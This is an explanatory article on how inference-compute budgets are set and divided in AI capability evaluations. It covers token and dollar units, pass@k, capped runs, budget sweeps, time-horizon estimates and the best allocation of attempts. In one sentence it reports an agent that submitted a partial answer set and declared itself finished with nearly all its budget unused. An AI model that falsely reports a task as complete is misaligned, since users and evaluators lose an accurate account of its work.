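# Pooled versus per-item compute budgets in AI capability evaluation

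## Budgets, test items and scores

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. Each task is an item, and the whole set is a suite. A suite that many developers run to compare results is usually called a benchmark. Language models tend to solve more items when they can use more inference compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model. The extra compute lets them reason at greater length, run code and read the output, or abandon a bad answer and start over. An evaluator has to set a budget for inference compute and decide how to divide it among the items.

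How compute is divided among test items rarely gets much discussion. Most benchmarks budget each task in isolation, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *$R^3$-Bench*, so the question of moving compute between items never comes up. Even the size of the limit often goes unreported. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 published sources of scores on the benchmarks they used. Of these, 42 documented no token limit and 57 no cost limit.

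### Tokens, hours and dollars

The usual unit of a budget is the token, a piece of text that may be a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Models read and write in tokens, and each model family has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into them. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, ran ten tokenisers over eight kinds of text. The highest and lowest numbers of characters per token differed by roughly 20 to 50 percent for most kinds of text, and by 100 percent for numbers and emoji. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" is four tokens in one tokeniser and nine in another. A cap of one million tokens therefore gives some models noticeably more text to work with than others.

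Evaluators also disagree about which tokens count. McFadyen and colleagues count every token the tested model reads, writes or uses for reasoning, while *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts only the reasoning tokens the model generates. These totals can differ greatly for an agent (a model that works through tools over many steps), since it may re-read its own growing record at every step. Some evaluators weight the tokens instead. In *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), an input token counts as 0.17 of an output token, because the tested model costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an output token counts as two input tokens, and an input token already in the server's cache counts as a tenth of an uncached one. Each run is limited to 5 million weighted tokens and ten hours.

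Underneath the tokens are arithmetic operations and memory traffic, and a token does not stand for a fixed amount of either. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, give the operations that a model needs to read a prompt of $T$ tokens. For a model in which every layer attends to the whole prompt, their formula reduces to

$$F = 2N_aT + dLT^2,$$

where $N_a$ is the number of parameters in use, $L$ the number of layers and $d$ the width of the attention mechanism. The first term makes a token more expensive in a bigger model, and the second makes it more expensive in a longer prompt. When the model writes, the bottleneck is memory. For each new token the hardware has to read the model's weights, $W$ bytes, but it reads them once for all $n$ requests that it is serving together, and then reads each request's own stored context, $K$ bytes. The traffic per token is $W/n + K$,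 so the same token costs less on a busy machine than on an idle one. Aun and colleagues prove that no meter can add up across requests, ignore the other traffic on the machine and match the true cost exactly, all at once.

Hours also depend on hardware and traffic, so a time limit is hard to convert into tokens. TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, limits its items by time, and SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, limits them by turns (one turn is one step of the model). To put these limits on a common scale, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens their own runs had used by the point where each published limit would have stopped them. For SWE-Bench Pro, the published range of 50 to 250 turns corresponded to 473,000 to 16 million tokens. Token use grew about 34-fold over a fivefold increase in turns, presumably because later turns re-read a longer history.

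Dollars are the natural unit for a buyer, but dollar figures depend on a price list. At the prices used in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one dollar buys about 1.6 million output tokens from GPT-OSS-120B and 50,000 from Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another model in the paper, costs about half as much off-peak, so the price of an identical run can double with the time of day. A token budget works well enough for comparing a model with itself, but comparisons across models need at least a dollar figure as well.

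### Attempts, pass rates and verifiers

An attempt is one run of a model on one item, which ends when the model submits an answer or exhausts the budget. Model output is partly random, so two attempts at the same item can end differently. The pass rate $p$ is the probability that one independent attempt succeeds. It depends on the budget, so $p_i(b)$ denotes the pass rate on item $i$ with a budget of $b$.

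A suite score is normally the plain mean over items. If each of $N$ items earns one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, and item $i$ gets a budget $b_i$ for a single attempt, the expected score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(b_i).$$

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, gives partial credit, and Fan and colleagues assign different point values to different questions. In these variants, each item still contributes to the score separately, and dividing a budget means choosing the numbers $b_1,\dots,b_N$.

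Evaluators often allow several attempts and count the item as solved if any of them succeeds. The probability of that is pass@k, where $k$ is the number of attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

An item with a pass rate of 10 percent has a pass@10 of about 65 percent. The true $p$ is unknown, though, and the obvious move of putting the observed pass rate into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The remedy there is to run $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ successes, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would contain at least one success:

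$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two successes in ten attempts and $k=5$ this comes to 78 percent, where the naive formula gives 67.

The pass@k formula requires independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against treating the test cases of a single submission as separate attempts. Pass@k for a suite has to be the average of the items' own pass@k values, because applying the formula to the average pass rate can give the wrong result. Suppose a model always solves one of two items and never solves the other. The average pass rate is one half, so the formula gives $1-(1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9 percent, for ten attempts, but ten attempts at each item still solve exactly one of the two.

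Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. A verifier is a check that does this, such as the unit tests attached to a programming task or a program that checks formal proofs. Without one, a model may find a correct answer but fail to submit it. Yang and colleagues write the chance of a correct submission as the chance that at least one candidate is correct, multiplied by the chance of choosing a correct candidate when there is one. They compared ways of choosing from 500 saved sets of three candidate programs. Picking the program that passed most of the task's public examples gave 453 correct submissions, while letting the model judge its own candidates gave 376. The judging step sometimes returned nothing usable, and keeping the first available candidate in those cases would have recovered 61 correct submissions.

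Verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers, and repeated attempts give them more chances to do so. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $q$, then $k$ wrong answers produce at least one false success with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. McFadyen and colleagues used a small language model to grade Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and checked its verdicts against two stronger models. The small model had accepted one of 2,186 incorrect answers. At that rate, about 0.05 percent, false acceptances would inflate scores by at most 0.5 percent over ten attempts and 4.9 percent over a hundred. At a rate of 1 percent, ten attempts could inflate scores by almost 10 percent. The small model had also rejected 22 of 184 correct answers, which lowers scores.

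### Three ways to divide a total

Let $B$ be the total budget for the suite. The three divisions differ in what they permit $b_i$ to be.

| Division | Rule | Result in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Per-item cap | $b_i \le c$ for every item; with equal caps, $c = B/N$ | 0 of 10 items |
| Pooled budget | $\sum_i b_i \le B$, and no other limit | 2 of 10 items |
| Concentrated budget | $b_j \le B$ for one chosen item $j$, nothing for the rest | the chosen item, whichever it is |

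Suppose a model has a total of 10 million tokens for a suite of ten items, and it always solves an item with 5 million tokens but never with fewer. The result then depends only on how the tokens are allocated. Equal caps allow 1 million tokens per item, so every attempt stops at a fifth of the tokens it needs and the score is zero. A pooled budget can cover two items in full, for a score of 20 percent. Concentrating the budget on one item lets the model solve whichever item the evaluator chooses, with 5 million tokens left over.

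Real items don't have such sharp thresholds, and a pool makes it possible to solve two items but doesn't guarantee it. If whoever controls the pool spreads it evenly, the result is again zero, and finding the best division is a separate problem. With the best division, a pool never solves fewer items than equal caps or a concentrated budget, because the pool's rule allows both.

The evaluator also chooses whether to use each item's budget serially (one long attempt) or in parallel (several shorter, independent attempts). If one item in the example gets 10 million tokens, a single long attempt succeeds, as do two attempts of 5 million each, but ten attempts of 1 million each all fail.

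People use these scores to settle two different questions. A firm with a backlog of software bugs and a monthly bill wants to know how many items the system solves for a given total. A mathematician with one conjecture wants to know whether the system could solve it if the whole total went there. In the example, the system solves two items from the shared total, and it could solve any one of the ten if given the whole total. The score of zero under equal caps correctly measures what the system does when no item may use more than a tenth of the total, and it misleads only if a reader takes it as the answer to either question. Testing the mathematician's question across the suite needs a larger token budget, because each of the ten items needs its own run with the full limit, for a combined allowance of 100 million tokens.

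In this literature, "pooled" can also describe results averaged across experimental conditions. McFadyen and colleagues report a pooled gain of 11.87 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, which averages runs in which the model learned whether its submissions were correct (a gain of 15.47 points) with runs in which it did not (8.27 points). Each run had its own cap of 5 million tokens, and no compute moved between items.

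### Equal limits and equal spending

Easy items usually use far fewer tokens than their cap allows. If five of the ten items in the example needed only half a million tokens each, a model under equal caps of 1 million would solve those five with 2.5 million tokens and use another 5 million failing at the rest. The remaining 2.5 million of its 10 million tokens would go unused, because the caps reserve them for the easy items. With a pool, the model could use the same 7.5 million tokens to solve six items, the five easy ones and a hard one that takes 5 million.

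If an attempt at item $i$ would run to $u_i$ tokens before stopping on its own, a suite of $N$ items with a cap of $c$ per item uses $\sum_i \min(u_i,c)$ tokens, which can be far less than $Nc$. Yang and colleagues describe their budgets as "maximum allowances, not matched realized costs". They gave two methods the same ceiling of four times a single answer's allowance. One drew three answers and had the model choose among them, and the other had the model criticise its answer and revise it if necessary. On programming items, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 7.7 cents per item with the first method and 1.7 cents with the second. A single answer from that model cost 1.3 cents on average, although its full allowance of 131,072 output tokens would have cost about 16 cents.

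How often runs reach the token cap depends on the benchmark. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback, the token budget ran out in 34.5 percent of runs on TerminalBench, 7.9 percent on SWE-Bench Pro and none on HealthBench. The evaluators' software stopped the other runs because they kept submitting the same answer. Doubling HealthBench's cap of 10 million tokens would therefore not have affected these HealthBench runs.

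"At the same budget" can mean with the same token limit or with the same number of tokens used. Suppose two models both score 60 percent under a cap of 1 million tokens per item, but one uses 900,000 on average and the other 200,000. They tie at equal limits, but the second is probably well ahead at equal usage, by an amount that depends on what the first would score with 200,000. Pass@k can cause the same confusion, because ten attempts with a full allowance each have ten times the limit of one. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this by holding the total fixed, so that each of $k$ attempts gets $B/k$ tokens.

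Publishing the average amount of compute used alongside the cap removes much of the ambiguity. A capability curve, which gives the score at every budget up to the cap, removes more. McFadyen and colleagues build theirs by recording the token count at which each run first reached its best result, then plotting the average score the runs had reached by each count. Each point on the curve is still a score at a limit, because runs that succeeded early count the same as runs that succeeded just before the limit. The curve is also accurate only if a model would have worked the same way with a small budget as it did with a large one, which is doubtful for any model that has access to its remaining budget.

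## What a per-item cap does to a score

A run that hits its token cap normally scores zero, the same as a run that finishes with a wrong answer, even though the model might have answered correctly with more tokens.

### Runs that end at the cap

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial closes while some patients are still alive. They know that each of those patients survived until the trial closed, but not how much longer, and they call such an observation right-censored. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Suppose a response would finish on its own after $T$ tokens and the cap is $C$. The evaluator observes only $\min(T,C)$ and whether the response finished correctly, finished incorrectly, or was still unfinished at the cap.

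In one example, a small Qwen model was asked for the least odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$, which is 97. One response gave 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic error and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token cap, and the record doesn't show how it would have ended.

Let $U(t)$ be the probability that a response is still unfinished after $t$ tokens, and $A(t)$ the accuracy among responses that have finished by then. The probability of a correct answer within $t$ tokens is

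$$[1-U(t)]\,A(t).$$

Evaluators who drop unfinished runs report $A(t)$ alone, which usually inflates the score because those runs tend to be on harder items. In the budget sweep by McFadyen and colleagues, when models received feedback on whether each submission was correct, 65.8 percent of TerminalBench runs succeeded, 21.0 percent stopped because the model kept repeating an answer, and 13.2 percent ran out of tokens. Dropping the runs that ran out of tokens would raise the score to 75.8 percent.

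Counting the runs that ran out of budget as failures gives 65.8 percent, which is the correct score for that budget and a lower bound for any larger one. The upper bound is 79.0 percent, the score if all of those runs would eventually have succeeded. The same calculation gives much narrower ranges on other benchmarks: 64.7 to 69.7 percent on FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 49.5 to 53.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, and 68.7 to 69.0 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. All the upper bounds assume that a model stuck on one answer would never have recovered.

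The lower bound holds only if a solved item stays solved. McFadyen and colleagues credit a run with its best submission, so more tokens can never reduce its score. If only the last submission counts, a larger budget can lower the score. When they scored runs without feedback by the first or last submission instead of the best, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

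A cap lowers some scores much more than others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 six hacking tasks that would each take an expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of them on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

*Agent in a Bottle* reports the opposite result. Its agents try to turn a model's ability into a cheap artifact that can do the same job. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the cap and 48 fell clearly short of what the model scores by answering directly. When those 21 were rerun and allowed to go past the cap, the number falling short dropped only to 47. One agent submitted a partial set of 49 answers and declared itself finished with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left.

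### A budget sweep over seven benchmarks

The way to find out how much a cap hides is to raise it. McFadyen and colleagues did this on a large scale. To write their capability curve as a formula, let $s_i$ be the best score of run $i$ and $\kappa_i$ the token count at which the run first reached it. Then the run's curve and the average curve are

$$S_i(t)=s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),\qquad S_{\text{agg}}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i(t),$$

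where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise, and $N$ is the number of runs. Suppose three runs have a cap of 10 million tokens, and one succeeds at 400,000 tokens, one at 6 million and one never. The curve stands at zero until 400,000 tokens, then at one third, and at two thirds from 6 million onwards.

The main experiment tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, from May 2025 to March 2026. Each model attempted every task five times without feedback and five times with feedback on whether its submissions were correct. The five benchmarks had 12 to 100 tasks each, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. A model could make up to 999 submissions per run. Whenever the working record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so the run could continue past the amount of text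 a model can hold at once.

McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, both run with feedback and on a partly different set of models. The first has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden string, and a cap of 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network and has a cap of 100 million tokens.

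The table gives the average gain over the usual published budget for the five main benchmarks. Each average covers both feedback conditions, and the number after the ± sign is the spread across models. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the largest. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the usual budget and the cap.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the sweep | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
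|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's score rose almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's. Its raw gain was nearly as small as SWE-Bench Pro's, but its budget rose by only 37 percent. HealthBench's score was flat, rising by a third of a point as its budget grew 625-fold. This was despite a formula that favours late gains on benchmarks with partial credit, because it counts a run as zero until the run reaches its best score, however good its earlier answers were.

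The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains, so the average gain is a poor guide to any particular model's gain. FrontierMath has only twelve problems in this sweep, each worth 8.3 points, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half extra problems. Newer models may also have seen some of these problems in training.

A different starting point also explains most of the apparent conflict with AISI's July 2026 post, *More compute, more capability*. The post reports a gain of about 25 percent on software tasks (TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro) when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table's figures start at 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after most of that gain has occurred. AISI does not specify whether the 25 percent is relative or in percentage points. The average TerminalBench score at 10 million tokens was 65.7 percent,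 so the score at 1 million would be about 53 percent if the gain is relative and about 41 percent if it is in points.

Published limits on TerminalBench range from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. An evaluator who uses the lowest limit misses a large gain in score, nearly all of which the highest limit would capture.

#### Where the curves flatten

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score $y$ at the cap $c$ with the score at half the cap:

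$$g=\frac{y(c)-y(c/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

Growth counts as weak if $g$ is below one point per tenfold increase in the token budget, or less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. HealthBench scores had levelled off for every model within the benchmark's usual budget.

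The threshold for "still improving" is low, though. Two successes in the second half of the budget are enough for a capture-the-flag curve, which is based on 355 runs, and one is enough for a FrontierMath curve, which is based on 60.

Earlier models seem to have gained less from big budgets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated a range of token limits for two unnamed models, E and F. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, a much larger budget barely helped Model E. On the easier Intercode tasks, Model F passed 50 percent with 125,000 tokens, and nearly all the successes came within 2.5 million.

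In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that runs its own cyber evaluations, compared models from before November 2025 with models released that month. Older models often lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly led to more failure. The newer ones could use 10 to 50 times the typical budget. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

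With that pattern, the last few points take far more tokens than the earlier ones. If each doubling of tokens adds five points, going from 40 to 60 percent takes sixteen times the tokens. AISI adds that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

#### Telling the model about the cap

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling a model its budget changes the result. If it does, curves made by cutting long runs short could be wrong. They gave a 30-billion-parameter coding model 136 faulty programs to repair, four times each, and varied whether a cap was in force and whether the prompt mentioned it. The cap was only 1,532 tokens, enough for about two tries.

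| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no mention | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap mentioned but not enforced | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap enforced silently | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap enforced, with an irrelevant sentence in the prompt | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap enforced and mentioned | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap lowered the score by 20 points. Because the experimenters imposed the cap, the drop is due to the cap rather than to harder items using more tokens. The cap also reduced the tokens used per repaired program to about a twelfth, so a firm paying by the token might well prefer the capped version.

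Telling the model about the cap helped no more than a placebo sentence of the same length, which said the program was one item in a batch. Compared with enforcing the cap silently, mentioning it raised the repair rate by 4.4 points, while the placebo raised it by 7.2. The difference between the two was −2.8 points, with a confidence interval from −6.2 to 0.7. This model therefore showed little sign of planning around its budget, which supports using curves made by cutting runs short. I would not rely on a two-try experiment to decide whether the same is true of a frontier model with millions of tokens to plan with.

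### Long tasks hit the cap first

A flat cap is much tighter for some items than for others. In its July post, AISI looked at 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. For each task it took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is roughly a power law,

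$$u = a\,h^{\beta},$$

where $u$ is the number of tokens, $h$ the human time, $a$ a constant and $\beta$ an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long costs the model twice as many tokens.

A cap of $c$ then rules out every task longer than $(c/a)^{1/\beta}$, however capable the model is, while short tasks still get a full attempt. The failures that a cap causes are therefore concentrated among the longest tasks in the suite. For example, no model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, which takes an expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens.

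The exponent is uncertain and may be too low. AISI also gives round numbers of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Going from thousands to millions while human time grows 60-fold implies an exponent of about 1.7, well outside the stated range. The cap may be one reason for the low exponent. A task that needs more tokens than any run could use never produces a successful run, so the long tasks that need the most tokens drop out of the data, which makes the fitted line too flat. AISI describes the full analysis as forthcoming, so outsiders can't yet check the fit.

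### Time horizons and the pace of progress

The cap on long tasks directly affects the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimates it by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 80 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task, the estimated horizon was 16 minutes.

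Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the estimate for one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Both rose six- or sevenfold for twenty times the tokens. If tokens were the only obstacle, they would have risen twentyfold with an exponent of 1 and 72-fold with an exponent of 0.7. Either the models were also failing for other reasons, or the true exponent is higher.

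The cap also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. A slope 60 percent steeper than that would mean doubling about every 2.9 months.

For example, suppose an old model can handle tasks of up to 30 minutes and a new one can handle tasks of up to 8 hours, but the cap stops any task longer than 2 hours. The evaluation measures the old model's horizon correctly but puts the new one's at 2 hours, so a sixteenfold improvement looks like a fourfold one.

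The 14-hour figure is uncertain, though, because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI explained in its May 2026 post on the pace of cyber progress that it kept the 2.5-million cap partly because success rates without it were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate". AISI did calculate them in its July post, using a fit with a penalty that presumably keeps the estimate finite when a model solves almost every task.

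The 2-hour figure is puzzling because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. Failures on shorter tasks could have lowered the horizon, or the 2 hours could be a point on the trend line rather than the best model's score. The direction of the effect is well supported, though its exact size is uncertain.

AISI still has a fair reason for keeping the low cap. A constant cap lets it compare models tested a year apart, and an artificially hard test separates models that would all score close to 100 percent on an easy one. The result is a sound measure of progress under a 2.5-million-token limit, but not of the length of task a model can do.

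#### What newer models do with the tokens

McFadyen and colleagues split the difference between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis, reliability on all but HealthBench, and efficiency on four.

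Models that need fewer tokens per task also gain more from a big budget, because the tasks that come within their reach are harder and take more tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving at larger budgets. A tight cap therefore holds back newer models more and shrinks the gap between generations.

Averages also hide some declines. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite.

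### Budgets as a share of human cost

A sceptic could reply that a 14-hour task costs more than a 2-hour task whoever does it, so it is unsurprising that it needs a bigger budget. Ryan Greenblatt develops this point in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He writes that inference costs may rise because models are completing larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or because they are spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. He would reserve the term "inference scaling" for gains from the second.

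The distinction matters for forecasting because gains from moving closer to human cost end once the model is as expensive as the person it would replace, while gains from handling longer tasks at a constant fraction of human cost can continue. Greenblatt suspects that most progress during 2025 was of the second kind, but his charts use made-up data to illustrate the idea.

If tokens grow in proportion to human time, the cost per human hour stays constant as tasks get longer. If they grow as human time to the power of 0.7, that cost falls by a factor of almost seven between a one-minute task and a ten-hour one. AISI's round numbers imply an exponent of 1.7, in which case the cost per human hour rises steeply and models would first become uneconomic on long tasks.

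A flat cap is very uneven relative to human cost. In AISI's March tests, no run with a 50-million-token limit cost more than $60. If a human expert charges $100 an hour (a made-up but plausible rate), a 12-hour task would cost $1,200, and the cap allows the model at most a twentieth of that. A five-minute task would cost about $8, and the same cap allows several times that. To allow the same share of human cost on every item, an evaluator would make each item's cap proportional to its human time.

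Even so, a low cap is a poor measure of what a model can do, because a run that stops after spending one percent of what a human would cost has still stopped early. The objection concerns how to interpret the higher scores, and it makes them look more impressive, since a model that needs 50 million tokens for a day of expert work still costs less than the expert.

### What evaluators can afford

Large caps are informative, but not everyone uses them, mostly because they are expensive. The maximum number of tokens an evaluation can use is the number of items times the runs per item times the cap per run. For 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs each and a cap of 50 million tokens per run, that is 17.75 billion tokens per model.

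The five main benchmarks in the sweep by McFadyen and colleagues have a combined ceiling of 54.8 billion tokens per model, counting both feedback conditions. SWE-Bench Pro accounts for 30 billion of these tokens, though nearly doubling the usual budget there added 0.3 points.

Actual spending is far lower because most runs stop early. AISI's average run with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10, so 355 runs would cost about $3,550. A government institute can afford that for one model, but the cost is harder to cover with ten models, several benchmarks and a new release every few weeks.

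Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compiles evaluation costs reported by other sources. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents through nine benchmarks under shared conditions, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 a run. A single pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829. PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Running each item eight times would raise the cost of the leaderboard to about $320,000 and that of PaperBench to more than $75,000.

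With a fixed amount of money, an evaluator who raises the cap to avoid a score that is too low can afford fewer runs, so the score becomes too noisy. If all runs used their full allowance, the money for 355 runs at one cap would pay for about 36 at ten times the cap. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a score near 50 percent would rise from 2.7 to 8.4 percentage points.

#### Choosing a cap by cost per success

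Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very low cap, hardly any attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the cap rises, then eventually climbs again because most of the runs still going will fail. In the March post, AISI recommends finding the cap where the cost per success is lowest, as a way to estimate capability without overspending.

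The quantities in Jiang and colleagues' framework make it possible to say where the dip falls. Let $p(b)$ be the probability of success within $b$ tokens and $U(b)$ the share of runs still going at that point. If every token costs the same, the cost per success is proportional to

$$\frac{\int_0^b U(t)\,dt}{p(b)},$$

since the integral is the average number of tokens per run. Setting the derivative to zero gives

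$$\frac{p'(b)}{U(b)}=\frac{p(b)}{\int_0^b U(t)\,dt}.$$

The left side is the rate at which runs still going succeed, per extra token. The right side is the average rate up to that point. The dip therefore comes where the next token becomes less productive than the average token so far, and many runs may still succeed after it. Stopping there makes sense for a buyer who can start again on another task, but it is too early for someone who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all.

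#### Reporting the cost beside the score

Reporting the cost next to a score at least shows the reader what the evaluator paid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, lists a cost per task with each score. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard plots accuracy against cost, and its results show that a more expensive agent doesn't always score higher. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent scored 40 percent for $1,577 and another scored 42 percent for $171. On GAIA, an agent that cost $2,828 scored 28.5 percent, about half the score of one that cost $1,686. As Hugging Face points out, a leaderboard that leaves out cost rewards people for spending more.

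Cost per task is an average. An agent that spends $10 on each of 100 tasks averages the same as one that spends $1 on 99 of them and $901 on the last. A cap of $60 per task would not affect the first agent, but it would stop the second on the one task where it needed more than that.

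## How a shared budget is best divided

When a shared budget has no per-item cap, the evaluator must decide how to divide it among the items. The mathematics is simplest when the budget is a number of attempts that all use the same amount of compute, and each attempt at item $i$ succeeds independently with probability $p_i$. An attempt can be a single answer or a long run with many steps. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) analyzes this case and tests the results on a large collection of model outputs.

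### The value of one more attempt

Suppose the pool holds $S$ attempts and item $i$ gets $k_i$ of them, all assigned in advance. The task is to maximise the expected number of solved items,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{k_i}\right],\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N}k_i=S.$$

If an item already has $k$ attempts, one more adds $p(1-p)^k$ to this sum, because the extra attempt matters only if the first $k$ all fail and it succeeds. Each further attempt at the same item adds only $1-p$ times as much as the one before. The best division therefore consists of the $S$ attempts that add the most across the whole suite. A greedy rule finds them by giving each attempt in turn to the item where it adds the most.

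For a fixed $k$, the value $p(1-p)^k$ is highest at $p=1/(k+1)$. After nine attempts, for example, a tenth is worth 0.039 on an item with a pass rate of 10 percent, 0.009 at 1 percent and 0.001 at 50 percent. The most attempts therefore go to items of medium difficulty, because another attempt at a hard item will probably fail and an easy item has almost certainly been solved already.

Treating $k$ as continuous gives a formula for the whole division. Let $r=-\ln(1-p)$, which is close to $p$ when $p$ is small. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is then $e^{-rk}$, and the value of a little more effort is $re^{-rk}$. In the best division, this value is the same number $\lambda$ for every item that gets any attempts, since otherwise moving effort from one item to another would raise the score. Solving $re^{-rk}=\lambda$ for $k$ gives

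$$k^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\ln(r/\lambda)}{r}\right).$$

The total budget determines $\lambda$, which shrinks as the budget grows. Items with $r\le\lambda$ get no attempts, because even a first attempt at them is worth less than the last attempt elsewhere. Above $\lambda$, the number of attempts rises as items get easier, peaks at $1/(e\lambda)$ when $r=e\lambda$, and then falls. Bae does not claim credit for the formula, which is closely related to Koopman's 1957 results on dividing search effort.

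### Four items and sixteen attempts

The table gives the expected score for several ways of dividing a pool of 16 attempts among four items with pass rates of 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.001.

| Division | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.001$ | Suite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 42.9% |
| Best | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 48.9% |
| In proportion to $1-p$ | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 39.3% |
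| All on one item | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 14.0% |

The greedy rule puts its first two attempts, worth 0.5 and 0.25, on the easiest item. It reaches the 5-percent item only on the twelfth attempt. The sixteenth and last attempt is worth 0.042, about forty times as much as a first attempt at the 0.1-percent item, so the 0.1-percent item gets none. The continuous formula gives almost the same division (4.1, 7.6, 4.3 and 0) with $\lambda=0.041$. At this budget, an item with a pass rate of about 11 percent would get the most attempts, around nine.

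Putting all 16 attempts on the 5-percent item raises the chance of solving it from 18.5 to 56.0 percent but lowers the suite score to 14.0 percent. An evaluator who cares only about that item should accept the trade.

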